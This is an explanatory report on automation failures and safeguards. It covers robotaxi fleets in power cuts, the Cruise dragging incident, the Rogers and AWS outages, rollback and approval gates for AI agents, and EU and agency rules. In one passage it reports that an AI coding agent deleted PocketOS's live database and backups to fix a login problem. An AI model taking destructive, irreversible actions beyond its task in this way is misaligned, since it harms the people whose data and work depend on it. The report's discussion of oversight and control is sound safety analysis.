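All the cars in a fleet need to share one attention budget. The budget in the grid competition limits each agent separately, so 800 cars with a full budget of three alarms each could together send 2,400 requests, which the 20 operators would need two hours to answer.

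More staff would help, but few companies can keep enough people on duty for the worst hour of the year. An escalation rule therefore has to include a safe action for the time before anyone answers. A car could ask for help before it reaches a junction, while it still has room to park. If nobody answers by a deadline, like the one in the water tank's specification, the car could take another route or stay parked.

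### Changes after the power cut

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At the hearing, it would not say how many people it had added or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. City agencies wanted their "avoid the area" notices to reach the cars automatically, but Waymo did not commit to this. Since July 2026, California law has required a human to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

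Fewer requests shorten queues, but they also reduce human checks when a car is unsure. The loss of safety depends on how often remote workers had been correcting the car. Remote workers can also be wrong. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a fairly weak source, says US accident investigators reported that a remote worker told a car to pass a stopped school bus that had its warning lights on.

The changes faced a test on July 4, 2026, when about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, amid crowds and unexpected road closures. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), some stood there until their batteries ran out. Waiting too long was itself unsafe because it used up the energy the cars needed to leave.

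The company acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo followed the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. The flood still disabled one car, and another car blocked a junction. Both events were smaller than the power cut, so they are weak evidence of how Waymo would handle another surge of that size.

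### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless taxi that stops to wait for help can stop in a dangerous place. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. In one car, a screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

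Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause when service resumed in some outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

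Pulling over avoids the danger of standing in traffic, but it can also be very dangerous. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* summarises the engineering firm Exponent's reconstruction of what happened next.

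The Cruise car braked slightly, hit the woman and ran over her with its left wheel before stopping. It could have stayed there, but its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and its rule after a side collision was to pull over. The car moved forward about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h, dragging the woman underneath it.

The software also lacked two facts that should have prevented the manoeuvre. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because of an error in the car's estimated position. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her as a person. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

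Cruise published these findings together with a law firm's report on its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. This is a reason to be cautious about the legal report, but much less so about the technical account, which attributes the dragging to Cruise's own software.

A stop manoeuvre is an action like any other, so it needs limits on the conditions in which the system may use it.

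| Manoeuvre | What has to be true first | Where it was not true |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Following traffic can stop, and the car does not block an emergency route | Wuhan, 2026; San Francisco, 2025 |
| Pull over | The car's position is known, and nobody is in its path or underneath it | San Francisco, 2023 |
| Wait for a person | Somebody will answer before the car's position becomes dangerous | San Francisco, 2025; Wuhan, 2026 |

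Designers also need a default for when the software cannot establish any of these conditions. After an impact that might involve a person, a car on a city street should usually stay still by default until someone has looked under it. The choice is harder on a motorway, where standing still is itself dangerous.

### Bainbridge's argument

Escalation also assumes that the person who answers can do the job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to undermine that ability, because designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks. Those are usually the hardest ones, and people get less practice at them because the machine does the routine work.

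Operators who only monitor automation lose their physical skill first. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched the automation for years may have become inexperienced again. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which takes more skill than normal operation.

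Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By that measure, the 35-minute ideal in the grid competition was about right, and a 10-minute warning would leave an operator only partly informed.

People cannot make up for this by watching constantly, either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for the effects until the controller reaches its limit.

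Bainbridge acknowledged that the paper's evidence is mixed. In one flight-simulator study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a complex cockpit overall performance was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply in an aircraft emergency, presumably because the autopilot gave them time to think. Bainbridge did not measure how fast skills fade, so the paper does not show how much practice an operator needs.

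*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist. Such studies can identify the problem but don't reliably show how common it is.

The San Francisco power cut supports only half of the argument. The cars left people the cases that the software could not settle, and the power cut suddenly made such cases common. But lost skill is unlikely to explain the delays, because remote workers answer requests every day, and Bainbridge recognised that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. There were too few workers, and better training would have done little to fix the shortage.

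Automation can also reduce harm overall while making the remaining cases harder. Waymo says its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if this figure is right, it does not measure how well people cope when the fleet needs help.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Bainbridge's final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to intervene.

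### Override and fallback

The Mail & Guardian opinion article *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* distinguishes "human override", the power to switch a system off, from "operational fallback", the ability to manage without it. An organisation can have an override but no fallback, for example if its staff no longer practise the task or if its procedures depend on the software's analysis always being available.

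Waymo had an override in San Francisco that could halt the whole fleet. But halting a car leaves it in the road, and these cars had no drivers to move them. Most could still drive themselves to a parking place or depot. Waymo counted 62 that people had to retrieve by hand, and emergency crews moved two largely without help.

A fallback for the whole fleet would have been much harder. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each incident with a stuck car takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If none of the 800 cars could drive and 20 crews each moved one car every 20 minutes, the crews would clear 60 cars an hour and need more than 13 hours to clear them all.

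People outside the company also need a working override. A police officer who raises a hand in front of a car is giving it a stop command, and cannot first phone a remote worker to check that the car will stay stopped. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

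Operators can sometimes limit automation without switching it off entirely. The Mail & Guardian article proposes removing authority in steps as confidence falls. A grid assistant, for instance, could first lose permission to act but still make recommendations, and later provide only the underlying data. Waymo restricted its cars by road type in November 2026, when it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators had intervened after repeated incidents in construction zones.

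Steps like these still need people who can take on the work at each stage. The article recommends that control rooms occasionally run with part of the AI switched off, to find out which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. A taxi fleet could run a similar drill by having remote workers answer no requests from the cars for half an hour, on a closed course or with a few supervised cars. If the cars block one another, the fleet has an override but no fallback that works, and its owner should limit how many cars enter any one area until the fleet has a working fallback.

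## Rollback in the Rogers and AWS outages

Restoring a network's earlier settings can take seconds if engineers know which settings to restore and can still reach the equipment. In July 2022, a faulty change shut down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, and engineers took about 14 hours to identify the change. In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, repaired a fault in one service in less than three hours, but the services that depended on that service took almost 12 more hours to recover.

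Machine learning caused neither outage. Rogers staff made the faulty change after a risk-rating program classed it as low risk, and the AWS fault was in conventional automation.

### A risk rating that fell with each success

Rogers ran its mobile, home internet and business services over one core network of routers. Distribution routers connected these core routers to the networks nearer the customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, describes how Rogers was upgrading the core network in seven phases over several weeks.

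Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, then rated later phases as medium. Its rating algorithm took earlier successes into account and had reduced the rating to low by the sixth phase. Staff therefore did not have to test that phase in a laboratory, get approval from higher up or examine it more closely.

Five successful phases were weak evidence that the sixth would be safe. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The sixth phase also differed from the earlier ones because it changed how routers share routes, the directions for reaching addresses on the network. Xona Partners say that network operators normally treat such a change as high risk and test it in a laboratory first.

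At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, staff tidying up a distribution router's configuration deleted a filter that limited which routes went to the core. Without the filter, the distribution routers passed on full internet routing tables, and Rogers had set no limit on how many routes a core router would accept. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 the core routers had run out of memory and stopped carrying traffic.

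More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, including the operator of a national payment system, and many could not call emergency services. Some newer phones switch to another company's network for an emergency call when their own is unavailable. But Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call.

### Fourteen hours to find one change

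Engineers normally reach distant routers through a management network. At Rogers, this network ran over the same core that had failed, so engineers lost remote access to the routers, could not read the error logs, and had to travel to the sites. Most staff also had Rogers phones, which made it hard to call anyone in. Staff reached the operations centre about two hours after the outage began, and it took Rogers almost five hours to send out SIM cards from other companies.

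Rogers had made several changes that night, and engineers suspected two of them. At first they concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers. Xona Partners concludes that the number of changes contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on these routers, which restores a router's previous settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a set time. This reverses a change that cuts off the engineer's access, because the engineer can't confirm it. Xona Partners are unsure whether automatic rollback would have helped with the distribution routers. An engineer who confirmed the change in the first minute, before anything had visibly failed, would have cancelled the rollback.

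Engineers found the cause at about 7 p.m., and restoring service took another 12 hours. Rogers limited how many phones could register at once, because millions of phones reconnecting together could have overloaded the network again. It had learned to do this from an outage in April 2021.

Rogers has since limited the routes its routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. Its new risk algorithm would have rated the change as high risk. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), Rogers has confirmed that it carried out all the measures. When Xona Partners did its assessment, however, Rogers was still investigating automatic rollback for cases in which engineers lose access, as they did in 2022. The assessment relies mainly on Rogers' own answers, and the public version leaves out many details,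 including which change engineers tried to reverse first.

### The race between two AWS programs

The AWS outage began in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, lost its addresses in the Northern Virginia region.

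DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change constantly as AWS adds machines or takes faulty ones out of use. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines for each address. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect. On October 19, 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

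1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied one of these to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
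4. The fast Enactor began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just put into effect.
5. With that plan gone, DynamoDB's main address pointed to no machines at all.

The Planner was still running, and its next plan would normally have restored the missing IP addresses. But deleting the active plan had left the DNS system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying updates, and engineers had to correct it by hand. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one location, but not against this common-cause failure, because all three depended on the same stored state.

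Either of two simple checks could have prevented the outage. The slow Enactor could have compared the plans again at the moment it replaced one, or the clean-up could have skipped any plan in use.

### Why recovery outlasted the repair

| Pacific time, October 19–20, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main address stops working |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS records |
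| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work on the server-management system and start restarting parts of it |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system is again in contact with all physical servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover that is removing working machines |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends, apart from some backlogs |

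InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it disabled the messaging app Signal for hours.

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. Its management system holds a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical machine and has to keep renewing it. Renewal needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Existing virtual servers kept running, but a physical machine without a lease could not start new ones.

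When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out and went back in the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 machines need a lease, the system can complete 2,000 a minute, and an attempt times out after 10 minutes. If the system works on all of them at once, each needs 50 minutes, so every attempt times out and the work is wasted. If it accepts only 10,000 at a time, each group takes 5 minutes and all the machines have leases after 50 minutes. AWS engineers likewise limited incoming requests, and they restarted parts of the system to empty the queues.

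A backlog of network settings caused the next delay. New virtual servers started but could not yet communicate. Automatic health checks found some of them unreachable, took them out of service, and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the overload triggered a failover that removed working machines. A safeguard thus contributed to the outage, much as protective relays did in the Iberian blackout.

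AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a failover can remove and to test recovery from mass lease expiry. Its summary explains the outage unusually clearly, but AWS was writing about its own failure and left out how many customers lost service.

### What a rollback needs

Rollback has a basic requirement, which is a record of a state that worked. Rogers could in principle have restored the filter, but its engineers did not know which of the night's changes to undo. The record would have been more useful if Rogers had made fewer changes at once and allowed time to watch the effect of each. The AWS clean-up went wrong because it selected plans for deletion by age, which does not show whether a plan is still needed.

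The record also has to survive the failure. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, as reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was working in a test environment and deleted a storage volume to try to fix a login problem. The same volume held the latest backups, and the newest copy the company could recover was three months old.

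Engineers then need a path to the equipment that does not depend on what has failed. Rogers lacked one, and AWS engineers had to fix internal tools before they could finish repairing DNS. A separate management network helps only if its logins, power supply and telephone contacts are separate too. Rogers held emergency drills before 2022, but they did not reveal its dependence on its own network. A drill that barred staff from using the main network would probably have revealed it.

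Something also has to trigger the rollback in time. At Rogers, the first failures came two minutes after the deletion, which is too soon for a person to diagnose the problem. An automatic test could have monitored the number of routes arriving at the core and restored the filter when that number jumped. Choosing what to measure is hard, however. The AWS health checks marked servers as failed only because their network settings were late. A rollback that relied on those checks might have removed a good configuration.

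Even when engineers can restore the old settings, those settings may no longer suit the network. Suppose Monday's configuration spreads traffic evenly over ten machines, and engineers replace four of them on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's configuration on Thursday sends 40 percent of the traffic to machines that are no longer there. A plant can have the same problem when it returns from a learned controller to old rules written for different equipment. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives an example from office work, in which restoring a file from a saved copy erases a colleague's later edits.

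Similarly, a change in the network can invalidate a decision that was acceptable when a system first checked it, as Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and monitoring whether they still hold. At AWS, the slow Enactor correctly assumed when it started that it had the newest plan, but this was no longer true by the time it acted.

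Finally, users have to return at a rate the system can handle. Rogers had a method for this and used it from the start. AWS had no established procedure for the lease collapse, so engineers tried several measures before one worked. This stage took up most of the AWS outage, and a rollback plan that ends when the old settings are back leaves it out.

### Restoring settings and restoring a process

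*Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for software agents, divides actions into three groups. A *reversible* action can be undone completely. A *compensatable* action has lasting effects that a further action can offset, such as a mistaken notice that is later cancelled. An *irreversible* action permanently changes something outside the software, including physical changes that nobody can undo. One mistake in a physical plant often has effects of all three kinds.

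Suppose that software opens a gate by mistake and releases 100,000 cubic metres of water into a second reservoir 100 metres below. Closing the gate reverses the command but leaves the water at the bottom. Pumps can compensate by lifting it back. If they are 80 percent efficient, the energy required is

$$E = \frac{\rho g h V}{0.8} = \frac{1000 \times 9.81 \times 100 \times 100{,}000}{0.8}\ \text{J} \approx 34\ \text{MWh}$$

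where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ the height and $V$ the volume. If the water had gone down a river instead, the operator could only wait for rain to refill the reservoir and pay for any flood damage.

Cooling an overheated chemical reactor brings the temperature back to its setpoint, so the control screen looks normal again, but the by-products that formed in the heat remain in the batch. Suppose the batch contains 3 percent of an impurity and customers accept at most 1 percent. Blending each tonne with four tonnes of good product at 0.5 percent gives exactly 1 percent. This saves the batch but uses up the quality margin of four others. If the batch has set solid in the reactor, workers can only dig it out and throw it away.

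After a blackout, operators have to restore a power grid in stages rather than close all its switches at once. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone and use them to start the others. They reconnect customers in small blocks to keep generation and demand in balance. They can't rely on earlier demand figures, because a district that normally draws 4 MW might draw 8 MW after several hours without power, when all its heaters and refrigerators switch on together. The grid eventually returns to its earlier condition, but this doesn't undo any harm to hospital patients or factories during the outage.

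Software can also reach a point where only repair is possible. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how PocketOS reconstructed its customers' bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

### Approval before a step that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions justify more checking beforehand than reversible ones, because a company can't undo them if it finds a mistake afterward.

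As a hypothetical example, suppose an automated system makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 changes, and a $50 review catches nine in ten of those mistakes. If a rollback limits the damage from a mistake to $1,000, the expected loss without review is $10 per change, so the review costs more than it saves. If nobody can undo the mistake and it costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per change, and the review saves $9,000 on average.

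Several 2026 designs account for this difference. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for any action that a later action cannot compensate for. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) excludes irreversible actions from those its automatic recovery system may use by default.

Reversibility alone is a poor reason to relax a check. *Rebooting Microreboot* notes that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. At Rogers, engineers could undo the deletion of the filter by putting it back, but the deletion still cut off 12 million customers for most of a day.

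He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a risk score that takes both into account:

$$R = 1 - \bigl(1 - \max(BP,\ \gamma I,\ \lambda D)\bigr)(1 - \eta U)$$

$B$ is the share of the infrastructure that a change affects, $P$ the level of access it needs, $I$ its irreversibility and $D$ the sensitivity of the data. $U$ is the uncertainty of the evidence, which rises when measurements are old or missing. All five range from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the weights $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. The formula uses the largest of the three dangers instead of their average, so one serious danger is enough for a high score. The formula does not take earlier successes into account.

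The score still depends on knowing what a change can affect. In an invented scoring of the Rogers change, access is 0.9 and irreversibility, data and uncertainty are zero. If the program has a record that a distribution router can flood the whole core, it might set $B$ to 0.9, giving a score of 0.81. If it counts only the router that staff are editing, it might set $B$ to 0.05, giving a score of 0.045. Raising $U$ would correct for missing measurements, but not for a connection the program has no record of.

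### Proposals for AI agents that change networks

Researchers and network operators are working out how to let AI agents, mostly built on language models, change network and cloud settings. According to *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), operators would need a system in which the software that proposes a change has no authority to carry it out, and which fails safely when measurements are incomplete. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a similar workflow in which the model documents how to undo each change, and every change goes through verification and a staged release with preset triggers for rollback.

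Some proposed systems prepare for rollback before making a change. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool that an agent can use has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the contents so that they can be restored. If an action, such as a payment, cannot be undone, the system holds it back until the agents ahead of it have finalized their work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) would require cloud services to declare whether each operation is reversible and how to reverse it.

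*Staged release* limits the damage from a bad change by applying it to a small part of the system first. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), Ponduru recommends that a new version of an agent first replay past cases, then run in an isolated copy of the system, then handle a small part of the live work. An independent review comes before wider release, and the plan states in advance what would trigger a rollback.

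How much a small first stage reveals depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a bad change breaks 1 device in 200, and a company tries it on 100 of its 10,000 devices. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

With 1,000 devices, the chance is more than 99 percent. Staged release also works only if the first devices changed can't harm the rest. At Rogers, core equipment began to fail within two minutes of the change to the first distribution router, so changing one router at a time would probably not have contained the damage.

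He and Yu tested their approval gate in a prototype. An agent submits a change with its evidence, and a panel of two, four or seven language models reviews it. Changes with higher risk scores get more reviewers. The reviewers can't change anything themselves. The researchers used 500 invented changes to cloud systems, some modelled on public incidents, and kept 400 for the final test.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
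|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of identical models did no better than a single model, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. When the researchers simulated reviewers whose errors always coincided, the mixed panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 8.4 percent.

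These results are promising for software changes, but they leave out the hardest cases. He and Yu excluded ambiguous changes, in which they had deliberately withheld information a reviewer would need, so the 0.3 percent does not cover incomplete context. They also wrote the scenarios and decided which were unsafe, did not measure how well human reviewers would do, and included no physical infrastructure. An agent that can resubmit a rejected change would also get more than one try at approval.

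There is less evidence about rollback itself. *Can You Undo It?* sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far their effects can be restored or compensated for, and by default its gate requires approval for actions in the three harder classes. It replays recorded agent actions and tests recovery under controlled conditions, where simple undo procedures had limits. The gate also depends on the declared recovery method being real, since the system's operator has to provide the backups. Belter and Głąbowski list experiments on their proposal as future work. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

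Operators of industrial networks are more cautious than this research might suggest. The Finnish trade publication ETN reports on a market survey by the IT company Advania. Timo Lindfors, Advania's head of networks, knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He wants an AI system to present a rollback plan before each change, and expects companies to widen its permissions as things go well.

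The Rogers algorithm lowered the risk rating because earlier changes had succeeded, and the same reasoning supports widening an automated system's permissions after success. A record of safe changes to one kind of setting does justify more freedom with that kind of setting, but it is weak evidence about a change that can reach a shared core. Such a change needs its own laboratory test and rollback plan, even if the previous hundred changes went well.

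## What regulators and security agencies require

Official documents contain little about how far a company may extend a learned controller's authority. Security agencies, standards bodies and nuclear regulators have mostly published advice. The European Union has passed binding laws, but these also leave engineers to set the actual limits.

An invented case shows how much each document specifies. A water company wants a learned controller to run the pump that fills a town's open tank. Every five minutes, the controller would choose the pump's speed, pumping more when electricity is cheap. With the pump at full speed and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.05 m a minute. The tank overflows at 5.00 m. A float switch cuts the pump's power at 4.80 m and shares no sensor or network with the controller. The company has kept the old controller, which starts the pump when the level falls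 to 3.00 m and stops it at 4.50 m.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice comes from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners, in the guidance that also sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment. They advise owners to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. The word "limit" leaves open whether AI may ever act alone. NSA (2025), a co-author of the guidance, describes the advice more narrowly in its announcement, as putting a person in the loop for critical decisions.

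Waiting for a person's approval slows any system, so the concern about delay is mainly a reason to keep AI out of loops that have to react quickly. The pump has a five-minute cycle, so it is not such a loop. The company still has to decide what the person approves, which could be every speed (288 a day), one pumping plan each morning, or only commands that would take the water above a chosen level. For AI that changes the control logic itself, CISA and its partners favour something like the last option, where safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state prompt a person to step in.

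They also want owners to set safe operating bounds for devices, so that staff notice when a model drifts or someone tampers with it. They suggest that owners can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as they gain experience. This could catch faults that no single threshold would. But it would be a poor replacement for the float switch because, as noted for Taum Sauk, a model retrained on data from a drifting sensor may classify its readings as normal.

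The agencies ask owners to set stop conditions, which are thresholds at which the plant switches to a system without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard of performance or safety. They also ask owners to know how often the AI will raise false alarms compared with true ones.

For the pump, suppose a real fault starts in 1 of every 10,000 five-minute cycles, or about once every 35 days. A test that wrongly triggers in 1 percent of healthy cycles would needlessly hand the pump to the old controller about three times a day, or roughly 100 times for each real fault. If the test has to trigger twice in a row, and its errors are unrelated, needless handovers fall to about one every 35 days. But the second check takes another five minutes, in which the level can rise by 0.25 m. The guidance leaves the engineer to decide whether to require the second check.

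CISA and its partners recommend maintaining a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from a backup. This advice is mostly about rolling back software. The water company could restore last month's model, but it would have to decide who certifies that version as good.

Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The pump meets this easily because its old controller is still installed. The two valves at Yokkaichi would meet it through manual operation alone. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, but they set no minimum amount of practice.

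The agencies' advice on networks creates another difficulty for learned control. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent route back in. That suits their most detailed example, a program that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. But a cloud controller like Google's needs a route into the plant to send commands. The water company would have to either run its controller on site or accept a connection that the agencies advise against.

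The agencies warn more firmly about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. That rules out replacing the float switch with a language model. It is less clear whether choosing an ordinary pump speed counts as a safety decision.

All of this advice is voluntary, and none of it sets a numerical limit for a controller. It is also hard to tell how many companies follow it. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports limited information on where British operators use AI and whether they have safeguards for managing and recovering from its failures. RAND Europe is developing a monitoring framework with the UK's AI Security Institute to fill that gap.

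### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes binding duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 3 of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

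It is unclear whether the pump controller qualifies. Its purpose is to save electricity, and the float switch provides the safety function, but a malfunction could flood nearby houses, which seems to fit the second half of the definition. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. This description seems to exclude the controller, because a town's water supply needs something to control the pump. The answer may depend partly on the float switch, since a controller whose mistakes cannot cause a flood endangers much less.

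If the controller is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limitations, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The engineer has to identify that safe state. For the pump, it is probably to run under the old controller, provided that controller does not rely on the sensor that prompted someone to press the button.

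Article 14 gives people the power to stop a system, but it does not require the system to stop itself when a measurement crosses a limit. Article 15 comes somewhat closer by mentioning backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to competent people, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. The duty to suspend use is a kind of legal stop condition, but it depends on human judgement and would work over days rather than minutes.

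None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

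### Learned safety functions in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, distinguishes more clearly between machine learning used for control and machine learning used for protection. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning to perform its safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to machines with built-in systems of this kind.

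The learned pump controller would avoid this requirement as long as the float switch alone prevented overflows. Suppose the supplier offered to replace the float switch with a neural network that predicts overflows from flow and level readings. If the network counted as "self-evolving", the supplier could no longer certify it on its own. The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less certain whether the term covers one that engineers train once and then freeze. The supplier would need to settle that point early.

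The regulation also comes close to requiring a permitted action range. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. "Movement space" was evidently written with robots in mind. A pump manufacturer would have to translate the rule into limits on speed, pressure and rate of change, and choose the values.

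### What nuclear regulators say about limits and handover

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC). It sets no requirements and is not intended as guidance, but it explains more fully than the other documents why limits should sit outside the AI.

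The three regulators state that there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a larger system. That makes it hard to include a learned controller in an accident calculation like the earlier one for a distillation column, which needs a failure rate for every layer. The regulators suggest that conventional systems could limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, engineers can rely on the surrounding system and do not need to know how often the AI is wrong.

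No fixed range of pump speeds meets that condition, just as no fixed range of valve openings did for the first water tank. The conventional system therefore has to take the level into account, as the float switch does.

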